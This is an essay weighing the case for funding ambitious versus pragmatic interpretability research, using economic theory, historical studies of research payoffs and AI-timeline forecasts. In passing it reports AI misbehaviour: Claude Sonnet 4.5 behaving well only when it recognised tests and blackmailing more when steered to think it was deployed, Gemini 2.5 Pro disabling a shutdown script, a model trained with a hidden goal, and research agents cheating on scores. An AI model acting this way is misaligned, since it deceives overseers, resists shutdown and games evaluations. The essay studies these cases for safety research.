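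These motives should lead to different behaviour. A firm interested only in private uses would study its own models and keep the most valuable methods secret. A firm that mainly wanted to attract researchers would publish its most impressive results, whether or not they improved safety. A firm worried about safety would share its methods with rivals and want them to do more of this research. Anthropic shows signs of all three motives, and we can't tell from its chief executive's account how much of its spending each one explains.

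The theory predicts more clearly which interpretability research will be short of money. Firms should pay readily for tools that find faults in their own products, and less readily for a general account of how networks work, which every competitor could use. Anthropic's search for features and the larger mechanisms they form is at least partly general research, so the prediction does not hold completely. Testing it properly would require laboratories to publish how many researchers they assign to each kind of work. Amodei favours a law requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, which would provide some of this information.

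### Choosing what to fund

Even if firms do spend too little on interpretability, a funder still has to choose between projects, and the theory of underinvestment doesn't provide estimates of how much each project would benefit society. Suppose each dollar spent on a general theory of networks brings society $3, of which firms keep 5 percent, or 15 cents. Each dollar spent on a lie detector that works on any company's model brings society $5, of which firms keep 15 percent, or 75 cents. Firms would fund neither, because they would lose money on both. The lie detector is the better use of the funder's money, even though the general theory looks more neglected because a larger share of its benefits goes to others. If the $3 and the $5 were swapped, the general theory would be better.

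A funder also has to consider what firms would do without a grant. Suppose a tool for debugging one company's model brings society $8 for each dollar spent, and the company keeps $2 of this. The company will pay for the tool anyway, so a grant would mostly save it money, even though the tool has the highest social return of the three.

Arrow recognised the problem, and wrote that governments could probably do no better than estimate future returns from past ones, and spend more on invention if its average past return was higher than the return on other investments. That rule only covers how much to spend in total, so it doesn't help in choosing between two kinds of interpretability. It also uses an average return where a marginal one would be more useful. Arrow thought that choosing which research contracts to award was a more serious problem than how to pay for them, and cited his colleague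 Charles Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky projects. If Hitch was right, public money may go to the same safe research that firms prefer.

The theory doesn't favour curiosity-driven research over research with practical aims either. Nelson later thought he had been "partly captive" in 1959 to the idea that basic researchers take little interest in applications. His study of the transistor changed his mind, and by 2006 he believed that most modern science, including most university research, was in fields with practical aims. Directed research can also have large spillovers. A test for deception that any laboratory can copy is a public good in the same sense as a theory of how neural networks work.

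Arrow argued that early in a line of research, nobody has much basis for preferring one approach to another, so it makes sense to start with a wide variety and drop the less promising ones as results come in. This is a good reason to fund some attempts to understand neural networks fully while the field is young. It is an equally good reason to fund competing approaches, and to drop any approach, ambitious or pragmatic, that keeps falling behind.

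## The argument from unpredictable payoff in interpretability

Arrow advised starting with several approaches and dropping the ones that keep falling behind. This requires a way to tell which ones are behind. Nanda's team looks for evidence that the research helps with a practical task. Some defenders of ambitious interpretability object that nobody can foresee the best uses of basic research, so demanding early evidence could stop the most valuable work. Other defenders have specific uses in mind, and their case depends much less on the historical evidence about unforeseen benefits.

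### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because it was disappointed with the progress. The team now starts from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on current models that should indicate progress towards that goal.

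The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In pre-release tests of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and his team responded with steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activity in a network's internal state while it runs. They compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The pattern might have contained something that causes misbehaviour, which Google DeepMind thinks is unlikely but important to check. The method was useful even though Lindsey's team had only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

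Nanda's team contrasts this with its own research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The team spent much of 2024 improving these tools and judged them partly by how closely the features reproduced the original activity, but later realised it could not say how small the error had to be. It learned more from practical tests. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. But sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

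This approach still allows research driven by curiosity. Researchers may explore freely if they start with something that resembles future AI systems and set a time limit, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. At the end they have to confirm what they found with an objective test, which can be as simple as correctly predicting the effect of a change to the network. If they have no such test, they may extend the time limit once.

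The Google DeepMind team concedes that aggressive time limits might sacrifice some breakthroughs, and thinks that some of the field should do purely curiosity-driven research. But it expects that too many researchers already do this work, because they enjoy it. This is the right way for a funder to compare the two kinds of work, because it is based on the return from one more researcher rather than the average return. However, the team does not count how many researchers do each kind of work, and admits that it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

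Nanda has also changed his own estimate of the odds. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised the change as going from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". This alone doesn't make pragmatic research the better bet, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a high chance of a modest one.

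### Breakthroughs without a plan

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the historical argument in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He wrote that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible" to identify a theory of change (an account of how the research will lead to a benefit) in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

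Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches. Neither gave figures, and they could both be right because they were talking about different things. Ngo meant the origins of the largest advances, which were also the subject of TRACES. Shah meant all progress, much of which consists of the kind of gradual improvement that Project Hindsight counted.

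Ngo's claim is too strong if it covers every great breakthrough. Bell Laboratories was looking for a better amplifier and switch for the telephone network when its researchers invented the transistor, so its managers had a good idea of how the work would be useful, even if they did not foresee home computers. Newton and Darwin are also a poor guide to the odds of success, because most people who try to discover a fundamental theory don't succeed.

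Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that curiosity also drove most of the AI progress whose dangers now worry safety researchers. This is a serious objection to the usual form of the argument, which assumes that surprises will be good. Most of the studies of returns to research would not detect harmful surprises, because they measure patents, sales or productivity. Ngo accepts that earlier scientific progress caused some of the current risks, but thinks more science of intelligence could help fix them.

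Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, also appeals to history. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he writes that he has seen several fields, including neural networks, go from apparent dead ends to the centre of AI, which made him reluctant to dismiss any field. He encourages discouraged colleagues by listing other subjects once thought irrelevant. Theoretical physics led to the atomic bomb, number theory is now used in encryption, and digital communication relies on information theory.

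The list shows that experts can badly misjudge a field, but estimating how often they do would also require counting the fields that people called irrelevant and that stayed irrelevant. The atomic bomb is an odd example for encouraging people who hope to make a technology safer. Information theory is a doubtful example because Claude Shannon developed it at Bell Laboratories, where communication was the company's business, and Isenson found it among the four bodies of science that contributed to the most weapons.

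Potts also offers evidence that interpretability already has uses. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for finding which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to design one of the best image classifiers of the time. Such cases show that studying networks can help make them more capable, but Potts wrote in August 2025 that he had no comparable success story for safety. Goodfire had used the excessively flattering version of ChatGPT to argue for interpretability, but Potts wrote that, as far as the public knew, engineers had found and fixed that problem without examining the network's internal mechanisms. The audit of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the following month, is closer to the safety success he was looking for.

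### Galileo's telescope

Bau told the story of Galileo at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in December 2025. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made fine lenses for spectacles. Bau compares this work to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a tube with two lenses that made distant things look close. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own and soon raised the magnification from three times to twenty. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary when he showed that his telescope could reveal ships long before they were visible to the naked eye. Then he turned it on the sky, where it had no military use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

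Bau thinks interpretability researchers should similarly use AI to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, "even if there is no practical reason to answer these questions". This is partly a defence of curiosity for its own sake, which no study of economic returns could refute. Bau also has practical aims. He thinks it is even more important for interpretability to help people keep understanding the world when AI does much of their thinking, and his laboratory works on detecting deception.

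A reader, Davi, objected that the story made Galileo look idly curious. Davi wrote that Galileo had spent years on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited a paragraph to give more context. The current version explains that Copernicus had proposed about sixty years earlier that the Earth goes around the Sun, and that Galileo found the idea compelling.

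The correction matters because a researcher can have a definite question without having a use for the answer. In the revised story Galileo was still doing pure basic research, since nobody had a practical need to know whether the Earth moved. But he knew what he wanted to find out, so the story doesn't support funding people to look around with no question in mind.

Galileo would probably also have satisfied Nanda's team. He first noticed the objects near Jupiter on 7 January 1610 and concluded within about a week that they were orbiting the planet. He could then check this by watching how they moved on later nights, which is the sort of test the team requires. Building a good telescope had taken months, but he had been able to justify that work to the Venetian Senate because telescopes were useful for spotting ships. Within a few years he proposed using the moons as a clock from which sailors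 could work out their longitude. He could hardly have planned this before he knew the moons existed, so the story does illustrate an unforeseen use, but it is weak evidence that a demand for early results would have prevented the discovery.

### Reasons that don't depend on surprise

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* mentions that open-ended exploration is unusually good at producing breakthroughs, but it argues mainly from foreseeable benefits. It compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers look inside a running program instead of guessing from its output. This would be especially useful for detecting whether a model is secretly working against its developers, which its behaviour may not reveal. Understanding why a safety method works should also help researchers predict when it will fail.

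The post also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious interpretability. One way is to identify a circuit, the set of parts that a network uses for some behaviour, then disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, the circuit for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads, which are fairly large components. More recent work has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But that work used networks trained to be simpler inside, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary ones. The post concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures.

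Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), hopes for a science of intelligence. He explained in an online post that nobody knows how to express an everyday concept such as "strawberry" in mathematics, so nobody could specify precisely what a very powerful AI should do with one. GPT-4 could answer questions about strawberries, so studying it might show what such concepts consist of. Bushnaq does not need to know every detail of the network, and expects much of it to be stored facts that would not resolve the confusion. He wants general principles, but he wants them in order to solve a known problem. Amodei also has a use in mind when he hopes to have the equivalent of a very precise MRI scan of AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

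*The pragmatic interpretability trap* gives a further reason, which is that a tool may score well on a proxy task while misdescribing a model's reasoning. For example, it might report that the model was thinking about being tested when the activity it examined contained no such thought. Researchers who choose tools only by their scores could then trust a false explanation. Nanda's team recognises the general danger, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying.

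Critics of the ambitious goal mostly doubt that it is achievable or necessary. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that a less complete explanation might miss the part that matters. Google DeepMind notes that features from sparse autoencoders still fail to capture some of a network's activity, and that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part did. In a companion post, the team says that nearly complete understanding isn't needed for a significant impact. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, argued that interpretability mainly explained results after the fact and might make AI more capable.

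Dan Hendrycks, another long-standing sceptic, called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability off his 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, which suggests the remark wasn't just hindsight. These objections concern what is possible with neural networks, so the history of radar or penicillin can't settle them.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the remarks about unforeseen benefits suggest the following argument, although none of these researchers states all of it:

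1. Research aimed at basic understanding has paid off well.
2. Nobody could have foreseen its most important uses.
3. Ambitious interpretability is research of the same kind.
4. Therefore funders should support ambitious interpretability without asking what it will be used for.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that couldn't |
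|---|---|---|
| Basic research has paid off well | Studies that follow grants forward and count the failures; comparisons between fields that received more and less money for reasons unrelated to quality | Tracing studies and stories of discovery, because they start from successes |
| Nobody could have foreseen its uses | Comparisons of results with plans that researchers had written down beforehand; histories that check what the discoverers expected | Productivity equations and estimates for whole economies, because they contain no record of expectations |
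| Ambitious interpretability is the same kind of research | Researchers' aims; tests of whether findings about one network hold for others | Any study of past research in other fields |

The first premise is probably true if it means only that research that includes a good deal of basic work has had high returns. It is much less certain if it means that basic research does better than directed research. Li and colleagues compared NIH grants and found that those that named no disease led to articles cited in company patents slightly less often than those that named one.

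The second premise is well supported for important drugs. Spector and colleagues traced about eight in ten of them to discoveries that offered no clear path to a medicine. But Yaqub and colleagues found that HIV grants, which had a very clear purpose, also led to many unexpected results in other fields. A funder who wants unexpected results can therefore get some of them from directed research.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The first two apply equally to number theory and sponge biology. If nobody can foresee what basic research will be good for, nobody can foresee that interpretability will be more useful than sponge biology. A funder who prefers interpretability must believe that understanding neural networks is especially likely to help with something, such as making AI safe, and so already has a rough idea of what the research is for.

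A defender can accept this and ask only that funders let researchers name a broad problem without specifying the product. This is much more reasonable. The OECD calls such work oriented basic research, and some of the best evidence of useful results is about research of this kind, including much of what the NIH funds. But this version gives up the claim that research needs no intended use, and funders can still ask why fully understanding networks would help with the broad problem more than pragmatic research would.

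### How closely the research resembles the historical cases

The third premise is weak if the resemblance depends on motive. Bushnaq and Amodei want to understand networks because they are worried about what AI might do, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives the same reason. This research is closer to directed research than Galileo's was, although "understand how networks work" is a vaguer problem than "make this propeller quieter".

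This may help the case for ambitious interpretability. Directed science supplied about 9 percent of Hindsight's events and undirected science only 0.3 percent, so defenders who admit to a practical aim can cite the more successful kind as a precedent. Isenson also thought that scientists were more useful when they knew engineers' problems in detail, and researchers inside AI companies are well placed to learn them. But he looked only at successes, and defenders who cite this precedent can no longer argue that the uses of their research are impossible to foresee.

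Sorting research by motive is no easier in AI than it was in weapons. According to Google DeepMind, the steering of Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. When they did, it blackmailed people more often. Isenson classed the transistor as directed research because of where its inventors worked, and by that rule this experiment is directed too. If we consider only what the researchers were thinking at the time, it was curiosity-driven. The leading example of pragmatic interpretability could therefore count as evidence for either kind of research.

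Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a pattern of activity that might make models harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind thinks it makes sense for Lindsey's team to explore because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement. That may be true, but it also means the time limit would have been a mistake for one of the most successful groups in the field.

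The resemblance could depend on content rather than motive. Stokes read Bush as defining basic research by its search for general laws, and the famous examples fit that definition well. Maxwell's equations apply to every radio, including those designed a century after his death. A fact about how GPT-2 does some task may be useless once people stop using GPT-2. Google DeepMind says that much of what the field learns does not transfer well between systems, though a few topics have stayed relevant for years, such as how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

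Potts is more optimistic, and argues that networks should be easier to understand than biological systems because people designed and built them. That is a reason to expect progress in explaining any one network, but it doesn't show that the explanation will fit the next one. Researchers could test whether explanations carry over by counting how many of the mechanisms found in 2022 models also occur in 2026 models. The comparison with physics is fair if most of them do, but if few do, ambitious interpretability would mostly produce knowledge about individual models.

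### Tracing four methods to their origins

Interpretability is old enough for a very small tracing study. AI companies used each of the following methods on advanced models in 2025 or 2026, and the history of each is fairly well known.

Steering played a part in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The version that Lindsey's team used closely resembles one that Alexander Turner and colleagues described in 2023, which also compared a network's activity on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Turner's team wanted better control of AI systems, largely for safety. Some of them had first tried the idea on a small network that guides a mouse through a maze to cheese, and found that subtracting a pattern of activity made the mouse ignore the cheese. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had shown that networks represent words in a way that allows a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman"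 comes out close to "queen".

Probes are simple classifiers that predict something about a network from its internal activity, for example whether a request is dangerous. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that they are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. His team and others at the company reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their research had helped Google use probes against misuse of its Gemini models. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name in 2016 while trying to understand what each layer of a network contributes. The statistical method behind many probes is older than AI, and Joseph Berkson promoted it in 1944 for studying how living things respond to different drug doses.

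The idea behind sparse autoencoders owes much to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1996 were trying to explain the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual part of cats' brains. Safety researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models in about 2022, hoping to separate concepts that networks mix together. Sparse autoencoders helped in a practice audit in 2025, when Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. Google DeepMind considers this a valuable exercise but an imperfect imitation of a real audit, because the teams received training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. Lindsey's team also uses sparse autoencoder features when it investigates new models.

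Reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, is the simplest of the four. Nanda's team used it to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the team stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The method originated outside interpretability. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google popularised chains of thought in 2022 because they made models better at arithmetic and other reasoning.

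| Method | Recent research event and its aim | Earlier research event and its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 2023: controlling AI systems | 2013: finding out what networks learn about words |
| Probes | 2016: understanding the layers of a network | 1944: measuring responses to drugs |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2022–2023: separating the concepts in a network for the sake of safety | 1996: explaining cells in the brain; from 1959: discovering how those cells respond to images |
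| Reading the chain of thought | 2022: making models better at reasoning | – |

The choice of starting date affects the result here too. None of the four recent events is clearly undirected, though the work on probes might be. Of all eight events, the two studies of vision are clearly undirected, and the research on probes and on words might be. The undirected share is therefore 0 to 25 percent if the search goes back only to 2015, and 25 to 50 percent if it goes back to the 1940s. Some of the older events may not have been necessary. Turner and colleagues might have tried subtracting one pattern from another without knowing about word arithmetic, just as Knoll and Ruska built their microscope without de Broglie's theory.

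None of these methods required anyone to understand a whole network, which supports the pragmatists' claim that partial understanding can be useful. But this is unsurprising, because nobody has ever fully understood a large network, so no method could have relied on such understanding. Of the four methods, only the sparse autoencoder owes much to the ambitious programme. It has been good for discovering the unexpected but disappointing for several other purposes, and one case is too few to judge the programme by. The maze experiment is a warning to the pragmatists, because Google DeepMind does not include toy models among the settings where it recommends free exploration, yet a toy model contributed to its favourite example.

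A list of methods that companies use leaves out the methods they don't use, so it has the same survivorship bias as Hindsight and TRACES. Most of the evidence of use also comes from Nanda's team, which prefers simple methods and is likely to notice when they work. Using the relative-yield formula to compare the ambitious and pragmatic approaches requires knowing how much effort went into each, which nobody has counted. The count would be fairly easy for a short period. A researcher could take every paper from one interpretability workshop in 2023, classify each paper's aims from its text without looking up what happened next, and then check which papers contributed to a method that an AI company has used.

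## Long research lags and short AI timelines

Even if ambitious interpretability succeeds, it may come too late to make AI safer. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, companies could deploy such systems years before anyone could reliably diagnose their problems.

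### How long earlier research took

The historical studies give little comfort, because the research they covered often took a decade or more to become useful. Each study started and stopped its clock at different points, so it would be a mistake to average the figures:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Last academic finding the product needed | Product reaches the market | 7 years on average |
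| Hindsight, directed science | Research event | Use in a weapon | 9 years (median) |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Congress approves the money | Clear rise in productivity | 8–15 years |
| Hindsight, undirected science | Research event | Use in a weapon | Sometimes 20 years or more |
| TRACES | Busiest period of nonmission research | First use of the innovation | 20–30 years |
| Spector and colleagues | Fundamental discovery | Approval of the drug | 30 years on average |

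The longest lags are mostly for research that had no use in view, which is the kind that arguments about unforeseen benefits rely on.

### What a deadline does to slow research

Suppose that safety research is useful only until some event, such as the deployment of an AI system too powerful for anyone to correct. Let h be the chance per year that this event happens, and let L be the lag before the research becomes useful. If h stays constant, the chance that the research arrives in time is

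e^(−hL)

On average, the research keeps this fraction of its value. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate, so an h of 10 percent means a 9.5 percent chance in any one year.) The formula has the same effect as discounting, but the loss comes from the risk that the research arrives too late.

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. The nine-year lag matches the one Hindsight reported for directed science, and the 25-year lag is the middle of the TRACES range.

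| h | Value kept after 2 years | After 9 years | After 25 years | How much more the 25-year research must be worth than the 9-year research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 76% | 47% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 82% | 41% | 8% | 5 times |
| 30% | 55% | 7% | 0.06% | 120 times |

At 10 percent, a funder should prefer the slower research only if its eventual benefit would be at least five times as large. That isn't absurd, since a few discoveries are worth far more than the rest, but a factor of 120 is much harder to defend.

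The penalty shrinks if understanding stays valuable after the event. If research that arrives late still has half its value, then at an h of 10 percent the nine-year research keeps 70 percent of its value in expectation and the 25-year research keeps 54 percent. The slower research then needs to be worth only 1.3 times as much as the faster research to match it. Assuming that late research keeps half its value may be reasonable for Bau's aim of helping people understand the world. It is less reasonable for detecting a deceptive AI system, because a method that arrives after the system has succeeded is no help.

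The event might instead be the arrival of AI that can do interpretability research by itself. Understanding would still be valuable then, but the AI might soon have made the same discoveries without the earlier human research, in which case that research would be worth only the time it saved.

### How soon the useful period might end

Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach a certain level of ability, which is not quite the event in the model. They still give a rough idea of h, though they vary enormously.

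Some of the earliest dates come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026. They all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Halstead's August forecast for the AI Futures Project was about a less demanding milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is AI that the leading company would keep using for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers.

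Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Ten months earlier he had said it could be five to ten years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, Inc. Russia reports.

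A panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a much longer wait. Its median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares this definition with those of other forecasters.

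If a forecaster gives the event a probability p of happening within T years, the matching h is −ln(1 − p) / T. Treating Hassabis's range as a range for the median gives:

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Matching h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 38–92% |
| Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 | About 50%, if that includes 2028 |
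| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2–3 years | 23–35% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 27% until 2030, then 14% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | Median of 2050 | 3% |

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds quickly. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error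 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this explanation.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. On real work inside AI companies, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for flawed tasks. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have suggested tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is evidence against the very early arrival of AI that needs no human researchers. It is consistent with METR's finding, since AI that handles only short tasks can still speed up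 researchers who divide their work into small pieces.

There is also reason to doubt the late forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated it most. The institute's panel includes superforecasters. However, underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't show that 2050 is the wrong date for a very demanding milestone.

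A funder who can't decide between these views should average the value that research keeps under each one, rather than averaging h. If 3 percent and 40 percent seem equally likely, 25-year research keeps 24 percent of its value on average and nine-year research keeps 40 percent, so the slower research would have to be worth 1.7 times as much. Using the average h of 21.5 percent, it would have to be worth 31 times as much. Nearly all the value of the slow research comes from the possibility that the late forecasts are right. That is a good reason to keep funding some of it, although less so for a funder who thinks safety research matters most if AI arrives quickly.

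### Lags in software research

Interpretability may also reach practical use faster than the research covered by the historical studies, because a new method for examining a network doesn't need a factory or a clinical trial. The lags for the four methods that AI companies have used on advanced models offer some evidence. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 used steering about two years after Turner and colleagues described it. Sparse autoencoders and reading chains of thought each took about three years, counting from research in 2022. Probes took about ten years from Alain and Bengio's work to documented use with Gemini.

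These lags are mostly shorter than those in the historical studies, but they too depend on the chosen starting date. Steering took about 12 years if we count from Mikolov's word arithmetic, and sparse autoencoders took 29 if we count from Olshausen and Field's research on vision. The sample also favours short lags, as Hindsight's did, because no company can yet be using a 2023 discovery that takes 20 years to become useful.

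All four methods rely on partial understanding, so their lags are weak evidence of the lag for full understanding, which would include the time needed to achieve it as well as the time needed to apply it. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features Anthropic found would be at most about 3 percent of them. But he also notes that a year before he wrote, researchers could not identify millions of concepts.

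### Whether AI can speed up interpretability

AI systems might do much of the remaining work themselves. But if AI doubles the speed of both interpretability research and AI development, L halves and h roughly doubles. hL then stays roughly the same, so the research keeps about the same share of its value as before. Automation helps only if it speeds up interpretability research more than it speeds up AI development.

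Using AI to speed up research may also leave much of the lag untouched. Suppose a discovery takes five years of research and then 20 more years pass before anyone sees a use for it, as happened with some of the research behind blood pressure drugs. Making the research ten times faster only shortens the total from 25 years to 20.5. To shorten the other 20 years, AI would also have to be good at noticing uses for old discoveries.

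The most encouraging experiment concerns safety training, not interpretability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the leading method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human method after an average of 6.4 hours.

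The comparison favored the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also chose problems that already had good tests, the kind on which automation should work best.

Agents have done less well at interpretability itself. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested whether they could find the sparse autoencoder feature that best matched a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features of one model. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that responded to the right texts. But when researchers used the chosen features to steer the model, the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts'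 scored 57.8. This weakness is important because steering is what made interpretability useful in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

It is also unclear whether agents can be trusted when they appear to succeed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that agents' explanations seemed to agree with those of human experts, but this agreement hid problems with the evaluation. Often nobody knows the correct explanation, and an agent may give a different answer each time it runs.

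*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that this difficulty could make automated safety research dangerous. One reason it gives is that training agents to win human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten agents that agree are not ten independent checks. Repeated experiments eventually corrected physicists' belief that light travels through an "aether", but people might discover a mistake about a dangerous AI system only after deploying it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that faster agents may not shorten the time people need to check the work, which is part of the research lag.

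In mathematics, checking can become the slow part of research. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It has more than 17 million lines, written in a language a computer can check. An independent specialist finished a series of technical checks within a week, but mathematicians still have to make sense of the proof. An equally long account of a neural network would be harder to check, and the people relying on it would still not understand the network.

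### Giving automated researchers something to build on

Early basic research could be valuable even if people never find a use for it, because automated researchers might. The research would then only need to be ready by the time capable agents arrive, and the agents could do the rest quickly. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes hypotheses about networks and tests them using a library of 32 existing interpretability methods. The agents in Tan and colleagues' experiment also depended on earlier work, because they searched a collection of features that people had already built.

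These examples show that agents use earlier research, but not how much worse they would do without it. Chen and colleagues' experiment can't measure this either, because every run began with a survey of the existing literature. They found that starting agents from a human researcher's idea was no better than letting them choose their own direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current tools for examining a network's internal activity have not clearly helped interpretability agents. Agents can also investigate a model just by testing its behaviour.

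Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether recent interpretability work gives agents a head start. They could give one group of agents all the interpretability methods published by 2026 and another group only those published by 2022, then ask both to find hidden faults in the same models. If the first group did much better, that would be good evidence of a head start. Testing the methods that came from ambitious research separately would show whether that part of the field had contributed.

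Until someone does this, the case is strongest for research that produces things agents can readily use, such as datasets, tools and reliable tests. Some ambitious research qualifies, because researchers already have a test that scores proposed circuits, and agents could try to improve the score. But the score would need protection against cheating. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

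### Slowing AI development

A slowdown would give all safety research more time. Amodei suggested in 2025 that if democracies had a lead of one or two years over their rivals, they could spend part of that lead improving interpretability before building the most powerful AI. In September 2026 he called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume no substantial slowdown, so expecting one implies a lower h than theirs.

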